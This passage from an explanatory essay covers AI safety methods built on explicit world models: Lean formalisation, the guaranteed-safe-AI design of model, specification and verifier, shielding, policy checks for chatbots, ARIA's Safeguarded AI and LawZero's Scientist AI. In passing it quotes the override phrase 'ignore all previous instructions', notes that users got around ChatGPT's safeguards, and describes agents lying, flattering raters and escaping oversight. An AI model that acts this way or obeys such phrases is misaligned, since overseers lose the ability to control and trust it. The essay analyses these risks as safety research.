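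The researchers also tested the model on choosing between two plans in each of three situations. It chose correctly every time, although random guessing would also get all three right one time in eight. It overrated the worse plan for fighting zombies, predicting 1.67 units of damage per second when the real figure was 1.0.

Khan and colleagues value such models partly because people can read and edit them. But the experiments on both systems measured prediction and planning, not whether a person could find a wrong law.

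### Probabilities from a language model

Researchers have published many Bayesian networks with their full probability tables, which can be compared with a language model's estimates. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) kept the graphs of 80 of these networks and asked language models to fill in the probabilities, such as how likely a smoker is to develop lung cancer. The models' answers were closer to the published tables than two weak baselines, random and uniform numbers.

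They were more useful in combination with data. If the language model gives an outcome a probability q, and the outcome occurs in c of n observed cases, the combined estimate is

(α × q + c) / (α + n)

where α is the number of cases that the language model's opinion counts for. Suppose q is 0.2, α is 10, and none of five smokers in a small data set has cancer. The data alone would put the risk at zero, and the combined estimate is 2/15, or 13%. Estimates of this kind were better than those that started from uniform probabilities, even with plenty of data, and they made the networks more accurate as classifiers.

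Language models can also propose the arrows, but the usual tests make it hard to tell how well they do it. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses ten data sets, seven of them standard benchmarks. One, a small network about lung disease called Asia, dates from 1988 and appears in many textbooks, so a language model may simply remember its arrows. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) uses 26 published networks and gives the language model background information from the same publications that justify the graphs. A high score in such a test shows that the language model can reproduce an expert's graph, but not that the graph's arrows match the real causes. Observational data often cannot settle whether they do, because of Markov equivalence.

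### The enormous theorem in 24 days

AI has gone much further in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Rewriting ordinary mathematics in this form, called formalisation, used to be extremely slow.

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In November 2024, a participant in the Lean community's online chat suggested formalizing the classification as a challenge for AI, thinking it would be "hopeless trying to get humans to do it" (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2024). Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how AI agents did this less than two years later. The company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, who produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

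The Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification, took 15 people six years to formalise. The Chinese news report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a team that used AI to formalise that theorem and three others in about seven months. The report, published in early September, still described formalising the full classification as very far off, but Axiom announced that it had done this the following month.

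The work also corrected errors in the published literature. Most were minor, but 34 were noteworthy. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that a problem in one published argument led them to take a different route. In November the company released a second library, described in Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*. It turns a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into 16 million lines of Lean that other proofs can reuse.

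This was possible because agents can try thousands of bad proofs, and Lean will reject each one without anyone having to read it. No comparable check exists for a statement such as "tires are usually black". A reasoner can detect that it contradicts something else in the knowledge base, but not that it is false, and one white tire doesn't refute it. Unlike proved theorems, facts about the world also go out of date, as XCON's rules did. Games are an intermediate case, because a prediction can be checked against the next frame, but only in situations that the player has reached.

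### Right proof, wrong statement

Even in mathematics, Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check that the statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A correct translation says that there is some point x in the set where the function's value is at least as high as at every point y. If the translator puts "every y" before "some x", the statement says only that each y has some x with a value at least as high, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Another version omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, which makes the statement false. Lean accepts all three as well-formed.

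Attempting a proof will expose some of these errors. A false statement can't be proved, and a surprisingly easy proof is a reason to check the statement again. The project behind *Formal Conjectures* (2026) tests its collection of open problems this way. AI systems periodically try to solve them, and the results can prompt revisions to the formal statements. Sometimes the original problem was at fault, as when repeated attempts to formalise one of Paul Erdős's problems led mathematicians to refine it.

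The statement of the classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, says that its author has yet to meet anyone who has carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definition of one group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false, so the proof is good evidence against such errors. It is weaker evidence against a definition that lets too many groups onto the list, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

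How often do translations go wrong? The answer depends heavily on the material:

- *LeanSide* (2026) translated students' proofs step by step. Experts judged 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) unfaithful, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (18%). In 12 cases the system had silently repaired a small mistake, because Lean would not accept the step otherwise.
- *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 problems in a widely used benchmark that nobody could prove as formalised, because of slips such as missing brackets. Other problems had become easier in translation.
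- Of 290 recent OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI had not claimed that it did.
- Meta announced in spring 2026 that its AI had translated 26 textbooks. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, quote a critic who examined one of the books. Meta's figure for that book was 56% of the target statements, and the critic's was 0%.

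The *LeanSide* result is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use formalisation to find mistakes, because translation failed most often where there was one. In a simple case, Bastounis and colleagues asked a chatbot to translate a proof that factorised a polynomial wrongly, and it returned a valid Lean proof with the right factors. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was correct, but neither fact made the original argument correct.

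They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text. A text might define a number as the smallest one with some property when no number has that property. A standard Lean function returns 0 in this case, so Lean accepts theorems about a number that doesn't exist. The proof concerns the worst case, so we can infer little from it about how often ordinary sentences cause trouble.

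Everyday language would probably be harder to translate. Mathematicians at least agree on what "compact" means, and they may notice a bad translation when a proof fails.

### Compressing the world into readable code

Thane Ruthenis proposed in 2025 to build a readable world model on a much larger scale, by compressing a huge and varied body of data into the shortest possible program. The result would be a source of knowledge with no goals of its own, which people could use without having to align a superhuman agent. The argument runs as follows:

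1. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand bodies, economies and large programs by dividing them into parts. The world must therefore have a structure that people can describe in steps, each simple once the earlier ones are understood.
2. The shortest description of the data would use this structure, because it would record each shared pattern only once. For a thousand thermometers in a city, it would store the city's temperature and then each thermometer's small deviation from it.
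3. If length means length in a language people can read, such as Python, the shortest description should avoid neural networks, since it would have to spell out every weight.
4. If some unfamiliar language suits the world better, the program would have to define that language in Python first. The cheapest definition would be a chain of simple steps, which people could follow.

Ruthenis divides the work into three problems:

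- Abstraction-learning means finding the high-level variables behind many low-level ones, as the city's temperature lies behind the readings. Ruthenis considers the theory well developed.
- "Truesight" means recognising a familiar structure when it appears in a new form. Ruthenis has a conceptual account of this but no formal one.
- Dataset assembly means cutting raw data into samples that share a structure. Here Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas.

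One critic rejected the first step, arguing that skilled people often can't explain how they do what they do, such as how a scientist senses which idea to try. Ruthenis replied that people can retrieve and reason with concepts such as "cat" and "tree", and that everything they consciously know, including all of science, has this form. The critic answered that science is a biased sample of what people know, because it consists of what they managed to explain to each other. The critic's very rough guess was that a readable model would be about as useful as an ordinary one four GPT generations older.

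Another commenter doubted that any language can guarantee readable programs. Some Python programs are very hard to understand, and shortening them can make them worse. Ruthenis agreed that the plan relies partly on the world not requiring such programs. This seems to be the plan's weakest point, because the method rewards brevity without ensuring clarity.

Finding the program is also a problem. No algorithm can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, so any real system would have to approximate it. Ruthenis argues that human brains build models of the right kind with reasonable resources, and that the search need not itself be symbolic. But this argument relies on the disputed claim about human understanding. The plan remains untested, and the game models are only modestly encouraging. PoE-World needed over 4,000 lines of code for one Atari game and still got some detail wrong in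 most frames.

### Reading 43 million lines

Reading Axiom's proof at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 1,500 days. Bastounis and colleagues think mathematicians are unlikely to read even millions of lines. But Lean has checked the proof, so mathematicians don't have to read it to trust the theorem. A careful reader can concentrate on the statement and its 5,600 lines of definitions.

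Each law in a world model is a claim about the world, and no checker can certify the laws so that people don't have to read them. People could still read selectively in OneLife, where only laws whose preconditions hold can affect a prediction, so someone investigating one bad prediction can ignore the rest. This is harder in PoE-World, where many programs may influence the same outcome and changing one changes the relative influence of the others. Neither design helps a reader find out what the model is missing.

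AI systems could also read the model and report on it. Meta's project relied mainly on AI to check that its translations were faithful, and the critics still found fatal errors. Better systems will make fewer mistakes, but a plain-English summary of a formal model is also a translation, so it too can be unfaithful.

One could also avoid large models by writing a small one for each question. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), a language model writes a probabilistic program, one that includes random choices, for the situation at hand. The paper tests whether the programs' results match human reasoning, not whether they are correct. A program for a single situation can be short enough to read in full. But a neural network chooses the variables, and if it omits an important one, as the designers of the Thule warning system omitted the moon,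 the reader has to notice the omission without help from the code.

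## Safety proofs that rest on an explicit world model

If people can read a world model, they can look for what it leaves out. Some researchers also hope to use such models to prove that an AI system is safe before anyone relies on it. The system could be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof would be about the effects of its actions.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

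*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states precisely which effects of the AI system's actions are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must deliver packages in a warehouse without hitting workers or other robots. The world model would describe how everything in the warehouse moves, and the specification might allow a collision in one delivery in a million. If the verifier succeeds, it proves that the robot stays within this limit in the model. If the model leaves out forklifts, the proof is still valid, but the real robot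 may hit a forklift.

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because testing can find failures but can't rule them out. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, and users still got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

They rank the options for each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of them:

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Most ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
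| World model | A trained black-box simulator | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Everything people want, in every context |
| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | Tests that would cover every input if they ran forever | A proved limit on the probability of failure |

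The world model should ideally be readable, so that people can judge whether to trust it. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be easier than making the AI system itself readable. Their example is chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays it well. But chess is a favourable example, because its rules are exact and complete.

### How model error limits the guarantee

The total variation distance between a model and the world is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

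d = max |P(A in the model) − P(A in the world)|, over all events A

A collision is one such event, so

P(collision in the world) ≤ P(collision in the model) + d

Suppose the verifier certifies a risk of one in a million, and d is 0.01. The true risk could then be as high as 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, about 10,000 times the certified figure, because the whole difference of 0.01 could consist of collisions that the model misses. Certifying one in a billion would lower this limit only to 0.010000001, whereas halving d would nearly halve it.

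The distance depends on what the robot does. In Delgrange's warehouse, a robot trained mainly in the main corridor discovers a shortcut. The model rates it as safe only because the robot has rarely been there and has not seen the forklifts that use it. A model can be accurate for every route the robot used to take and still be badly wrong about a new one. A system that searches for the best plan according to its model will tend to choose plans that rely on such mistakes.

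Errors also accumulate over time. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.0001, this bound is 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. A robot that makes one decision a second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend watching for signs that the model is wrong and having a trustworthy backup system that can take over.

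The error is also hard to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than one delivery in a million would require about three million independent deliveries without an error. But three million deliveries without a collision would establish the same limit on the collision risk directly, without a proof. The advantage of a model is that people can reuse it. Tests of one robot reveal little about the next, but a good model of the warehouse can serve for both, as long as the new robot stays where someone has checked the model.

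A modeller can also build a cautious model, one that never understates the risk of a collision. The certified limit on that risk then holds in the real world without an extra margin for model error. For example, the model can list everything workers might do instead of estimating how they move, and the verifier can require the robot to be safe in every case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this approach for human behaviour because they doubt that any model of people can be both accurate and interpretable. The drawback is that the robot may have to stop whenever a worker is near.

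### Shielding a learning agent

Shielding applies these ideas on a small scale. An agent learns by trial and error, while a separate program, the shield, uses an explicit model to block unsafe actions. The model can be small because it needs only the facts that matter for safety and can leave out others, such as which deliveries earn the most reward.

Suppose the robot may take a collision risk of at most 1%, and it has reached the entrance to a narrow aisle. Entering is safe for the moment, but the robot can't turn around inside, and there is a 2% chance that a forklift will hit it there. The shield works as follows:

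1. For each situation, it calculates the lowest collision risk the robot could achieve by acting as safely as possible from then on. This is 2% inside the aisle and zero at the entrance.
2. It blocks any action that leads to a risk above 1%, so the robot can't enter the aisle.
3. The robot chooses freely among the remaining actions and learns from the results.

A shield that looked only one step ahead would let the robot in. A shield must also account for the combined risk of many actions, because a hundred actions with a 1% risk each give a 63% chance of a collision. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds safety information to the model's states and proves a limit on the risk that holds during and after learning. The proof assumes a finite number of states and known probabilities for everything relevant to safety.

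Those probabilities are rarely known in practice, so *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a range for each one and assumes the worst case within it. If the data put the forklift risk between 0.5% and 3%, the shield blocks the aisle. If more data narrow the range to between 0.6% and 0.9%, the shield opens it. The paper proves that its shield allows every policy that is safe in the worst case and no others. In its experiments, shields built from samples kept agents safe in environments with unknown probabilities, and the agents earned more reward as the number of samples grew. The guarantee holds only with high confidence, because an unlucky sample can produce a range that misses the true value. It also wouldn't hold if the environment changed, for example if a new night shift used twice as many forklifts.

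Another approach does without a complete model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) started from a shield that uses logical rules to judge safety one or a few steps ahead. They trained a second component on these short-range judgements to estimate whether a whole course of action would end safely. On navigation tasks in LogiCity, a simulated city, training with the combination was considerably safer than with the step-by-step shield or other safety methods, and the agents did their tasks as well as those with the step-by-step shield. But the long-range estimate is learned, so it can be wrong in ways that a calculation from a correct model could not.

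Shields seem most useful where the dangers are few and well understood. Delgrange points out that such methods need an accurate model of the dangers, need fully known dynamics, or don't scale to large problems, and that these assumptions don't hold in open-ended settings.

### Checking a chatbot against written policy

Companies can already buy a logic-based check for chatbots. In August 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, released Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. According to *VERAFI* (2025), a language model translates the policy into formal rules, each paired with a plain-language version.

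Suppose a policy requires at least 12 months' service for parental leave, and a chatbot tells an employee who joined eight months ago that she can take it. Once a language model has translated the rule and the answer into logic, a solver can prove that they contradict each other. But if the model mistranslates "at least 12" as "more than 12", the solver's proof will be valid for the wrong rule, and it will reject a correct answer that someone with exactly 12 months' service can take leave.

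AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is the vendor's own figure, and "up to" makes it a best case. It also concerns correct responses, and a checker that approved everything would detect all of those, so a buyer also needs to know how many wrong answers get through. AWS describes the figure more broadly in the title of another announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). It is more cautious in the product's documentation, where it warns that documents with nested conditions or contradictory statements may not translate cleanly into logic.

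Researchers outside Amazon have measured comparable checkers, though not this product. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) tested programs that check whether a language model's output follows its instructions. Each of the existing checkers it examined wrongly approved or wrongly rejected outputs at a rate of around 10%. The paper's own checker, which combines a language model with a logical solver, made 41 errors:

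- It wrongly approved 23 outputs because the language model altered the text while passing it on for checking, and the altered text did follow the instructions.
- It wrongly rejected 18 outputs. In 12 cases the language model misjudged a requirement about meaning, and in four the system failed to generate a checking program and relied on a language model's faulty judgement instead. In the other two, the language model invented a requirement or altered the text.

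None of these errors came from the logic. The tests used GPT-4.1 as the language model, which is now old, so current systems may do better. But the pattern matches the translation errors in mathematics, where a valid proof can establish the wrong statement.

A logical check can approve a misleading answer even when the translation is correct. Suppose the policy gives a customer a refund. "You will get a refund or a voucher" follows logically, since one of the two is true, but most people would take it to mean that a voucher is possible. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that checks based on logic will systematically miss misleading claims of this kind. They suggest having language models review the claims that pass the logical check, because these models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

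### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest project described here is Safeguarded AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives its budget as £59 million. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original plan for a "gatekeeper":

1. AI systems help experts write a world model and a safety specification, and people review every change to either.
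2. Other AI systems train a controller for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid, and search for a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A small, trusted program checks the proof.
4. Operators use the controller only if the proof passes.

Dalrymple's more ambitious political aim was to convince governments and companies that they could get valuable results from advanced AI while using it only inside such systems. In a simplified game-theoretic model, they would have reason to accept this restriction if it lasted less than 15 years and AI still delivered more than 5% of its unrestricted value during that time.

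The programme had set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, but cancelled the award shortly before applications closed in 2025. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each new frontier model had been more capable than expected, so models would probably gain the necessary skills without a dedicated team. Dalrymple had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen. The programme moved the money to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. The forecast about models' skills was right for mathematics, at least, as Axiom's agents formalised the classification of finite simple groups less than a year later.

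By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, who writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on the gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims instead to make society more resilient to AI, beginning with cybersecurity. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems whose connections now run over the internet. There is a precedent in HACMS, an earlier project of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter designed to carry people.

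This goal is less ambitious, but the method suits software because a program is already a formal object. A model of a program can therefore be close to exact, although the hardware it runs on may still malfunction. For subjects such as climate and epidemics, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. Smith recommended a similar change of wording in 1985.

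As with Axiom's proof, people don't have to read what the AI agents wrote once a trusted program has checked it, but they still have to decide whether the specification and the assumptions are right. Ammann therefore expects trust to depend mainly on that decision, and wants tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

An experiment on cloud computing suggests how much such tools matter. Administrators write formal policies that determine who can access which data, but they often struggle to tell whether a policy permits exactly what they intend. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a program that calculates exactly which requests a policy allows and has a language model simplify the description. The program then measures how closely the simplified version matches the policy, and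 discards it if the match is poor. When people in the study reviewed changes to policies, the tool raised their accuracy on the hardest part from 39% to 93%. Without the tool, they were usually wrong on that part, even though an access policy is far simpler than a definition of harm to people.

### Modelling bodies and minds

In 2024 Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argued against the whole approach. One of its examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The rover's engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

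Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an AI system that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting exactly what a new virus does to people would require simulating whole human bodies for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need detailed measurements to start from, and scientists had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain at that level of detail.

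Defenders answer that many useful guarantees need no such simulation. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the pathogens are on a list, the machine only has to compare sequences, so the proof needs no model of the body. This is a good reply for known dangers, but it doesn't cover a new virus that isn't on the list. Similarly, software engineers can prove that nobody can log in to a program without the right password, but they would need a model of every other computer on the internet to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown fault in one of them.

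Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the general worry that the world is too complex to model:

- The model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. This works for doubts that the modellers have, but not for something they never thought of, such as the moon at Thule.
- If AI systems become able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That doesn't quite follow. A dangerous system needs a model that is accurate for the one plan it carries out, and the model can be unreadable. A safety proof needs one that is accurate for every plan the system might choose.
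- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is the best argument for writing one.

The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds is unimpressed by the last point, and says of the three-part design in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Moving the problem helps if the model is easier to check than the AI system. A model of a login procedure is much easier to check than a neural network, but a model of how society will react to a chatbot's answers may not be.

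Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a machine matches the one described in the proof. It could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a customer using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems.

Some of Dickson's forecasts depend on how good AI becomes. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected little help with modelling before superintelligence. AI has since helped with proofs on an enormous scale. Language models can also write world models for simple games, though still with many mistakes. So far, AI has reduced the effort of writing proofs much faster than it has made world models accurate.

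### Defining harm

Even a perfect world model would not determine what counts as harm. A sample specification in the 2024 Safeguarded AI thesis requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

Checking this means answering a counterfactual question, which data may not be able to answer. For example, the earlier drug trial would give the same results whether the drug did nothing, which meets the specification, or cured half the patients and killed the other half, which is 5,000 times the limit.

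Other kinds of harm are hard to define at all. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that must never misinform people, which is hard to specify because even a genuine photograph can mislead if someone presents it out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and warn that a measurable substitute may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it.

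Their most practical answer is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts. Engineers can specify that a car must not hit anything, even though nobody can define in logic what a pedestrian looks like in every photograph. They could also use AI systems to criticise a draft specification or to find cases where two drafts conflict. This should help people find mistakes, but they would still have to decide which draft matches what they want.

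The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author of the 2024 paper, argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. But drug companies get their numbers from clinical trials, so the comparison is a good argument for requiring numbers but a weaker one for requiring proofs. Dickson also doesn't object to estimates of failure rates, as long as nobody calls them guarantees.

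The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, had more than 100 contributors from 11 countries, including Dalrymple and Tegmark. It describes formal verification as giving a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and concludes that current methods cannot provide strong assurance about how frontier AI systems will behave. It recommends further research, and notes that guarantees can also cover individual modules of a system, which leaves less for people to control. A verified firewall would be one such module, and could withstand an attack by an AI system that nobody understands, provided its specification covers that attack.

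## The Scientist AI, a predictor over plain-language statements

The Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that models almost anything people can put into words. It comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded in Montreal in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's central part, the Predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Each statement is a named true-or-false variable, as in a Bayesian network, but the neural network supplies the probabilities instead of tables.

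Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traces the misbehaviour of current AI agents to their training. The agents first learn to imitate text written by people with their own goals. They then learn by trial and error to earn rewards, including the approval of human raters, who may prefer flattery to the truth. The Predictor is supposed to have no goals, and its answers should depend on the evidence, not on the effects those answers will have.

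### "Someone claimed x" and "x"

In 2025 the Flat Earth Society's website claimed that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s². A language model trained on that page learns to produce similar text. LawZero's design would separate two statements:

- The Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards.
- The Earth constantly accelerates upwards.

The first goes into the training data as an observed fact, because the society did make the claim. The second is a latent variable, and the Predictor has to infer its probability.

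How much a claim counts as evidence depends on its source. If the society would publish this claim with probability 0.9 whether or not it was true, the claim leaves the probability of the second statement unchanged. Now suppose a laboratory reports that a compound is toxic, which it would do with probability 0.9 if the compound were toxic and 0.05 if it were not. If the probability of toxicity was 50% beforehand, the report raises it to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%.

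Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. Everything else becomes a record of who said what. Even "ignore all previous instructions" becomes a record that someone wrote those words, which should make it harder for a malicious document to take control of the system.

Bengio and colleagues state what this sorting step must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm. Sorting could be difficult because a published table of temperatures, for instance, might count as measurements or as a claim by its publisher. By default, they treat most sources as claims.

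### Adding an explanation

A second component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that bear on a question. The Predictor estimates their probabilities and uses them to calculate its answer.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", to which the Predictor might give a probability of 0.05. Suppose the Explainer proposes the statement "The temperature in Montreal will be above freezing that day". With invented numbers, the Predictor might give this a probability of 0.2, and put the chance of rain at 0.21 if it is true and 0.01 if it is false. The answer is then

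0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.05

Real questions would involve many latent statements, so the system would sample their truth values and average the results.

If the Predictor gave 0.3 when queried about rain directly, its answers would be contradictory. Training is meant to penalise such contradictions, so an explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion should be penalised too. When someone has claimed x, the Explainer must also include x itself among the latent statements. This trains the Predictor to estimate what is true in fields where nearly all the data are things people have said.

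### Predicting without steering

A footballer who plays for Brazil and cares only about making correct predictions could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. LawZero uses this example to show how rewarding a predictor for accuracy can give it a reason to make its predictions come true. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require a fixed set of training data that the Predictor's answers cannot affect. Their requirement of consequence-invariance means that nothing in training, including the choice of which version of the network to keep, may depend on the consequences of using the Predictor's answers.

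The Predictor can still forecast the consequences of an answer, and the system uses these forecasts as a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the probability at 55%. Before releasing this figure, the surrounding software has the Predictor estimate the probability of serious harm with and without the answer. If it is 30% with the answer and, say, 1% without it, the software withholds the answer.

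A prediction can also make itself true. Suppose a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and investors will see the answer. Announcing 10% might scare them off and make 10% correct, while announcing 90% might attract enough money to make 90% correct. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such answers to software outside the Predictor, and that software must follow explicit rules that people can audit. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, would remove the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed mathematical rule. In simple cases the set is a range, with one end at the probability that would hold if the system gave no answer and the other at a probability that would be correct if announced.

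### The safety theorem

Training without bad incentives could still produce a dangerous predictor by chance, so Bengio and colleagues try to limit the probability of this. The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, raises the probability of that event by more than a set amount compared with giving no answers.

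The theorem groups predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal probabilities given the data. It then states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. The share after training is therefore at most R times C. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, this limit is one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the limit is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

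The proof takes only a few lines, so the strength of the result depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

They argue that R is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For 100 users to be severely harmed, the Predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each. If only one predictor in 100 would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

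R might be small, but this calculation gives little reason to think so, because a neural network's mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor that wrongly treats gradual flattery as harmless could approve all 10,000 replies because of that one error. The authors call the figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

R is also hard to measure. It describes untrained networks, and hardly any of those would predict as well as a trained one by chance, so researchers can't just sample networks with low loss and count the dangerous ones. The paper suggests searching for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

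They offer a simpler result that does not use C, for readers who doubt the assumption about it. With enough training, the Predictor should approach the ideal probabilities, and the system will then be safe if those probabilities lead to safe decisions. However, this result gives no upper limit on the risk after any particular amount of training.

The theorem also leaves out several ways in which the system could cause harm:

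- The Predictor could make honest mistakes because it had too little data or computing power.
- People could deliberately use correct predictions to do harm.
- The data might not reveal a hazard. The theorem judges danger by the ideal probabilities given the data, not by what would actually happen. If nothing in the data suggested that the rising moon can look like a missile attack, a predictor that missed this would not count as dangerous.
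- Many answers could each carry an acceptable risk but be dangerous together. The authors need a separate assumption to rule this out.
- Someone could build an agent around the Predictor, or several Predictors could interact.

### Evidence so far

LawZero's research page lists one experimental paper, on whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity. The paper does not test the Predictor. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

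Bengio and colleagues suggest that, in the meantime, retraining an existing language model on sorted data could show with fewer resources whether the method improves accuracy and safety. The Predictor itself is not supposed to start from such a model, because existing models have learned from unsorted text.

### Honest answers and acceptable answers

An AI system may know things that the people questioning it cannot check. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of training such a system to report what it knows, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl and colleagues use influence diagrams to define the problem precisely. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the system considers most likely. For example, a football referee who trusts a normally excellent linesman can be honest and still make the wrong call.

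The main example is a weather reporter, an AI system that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about these measurements, but no instrument records sunshine. If they ask whether the sun was shining, they can only grade the answer against their own best guess.

Suppose the developers assume that warm, dry days are sunny. The system has learned from other data that warm, dry days without wind are usually foggy at this weather station. No such days appear in the graded examples:

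| Weather | In the graded examples? | Honest answer | Answer the developers would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
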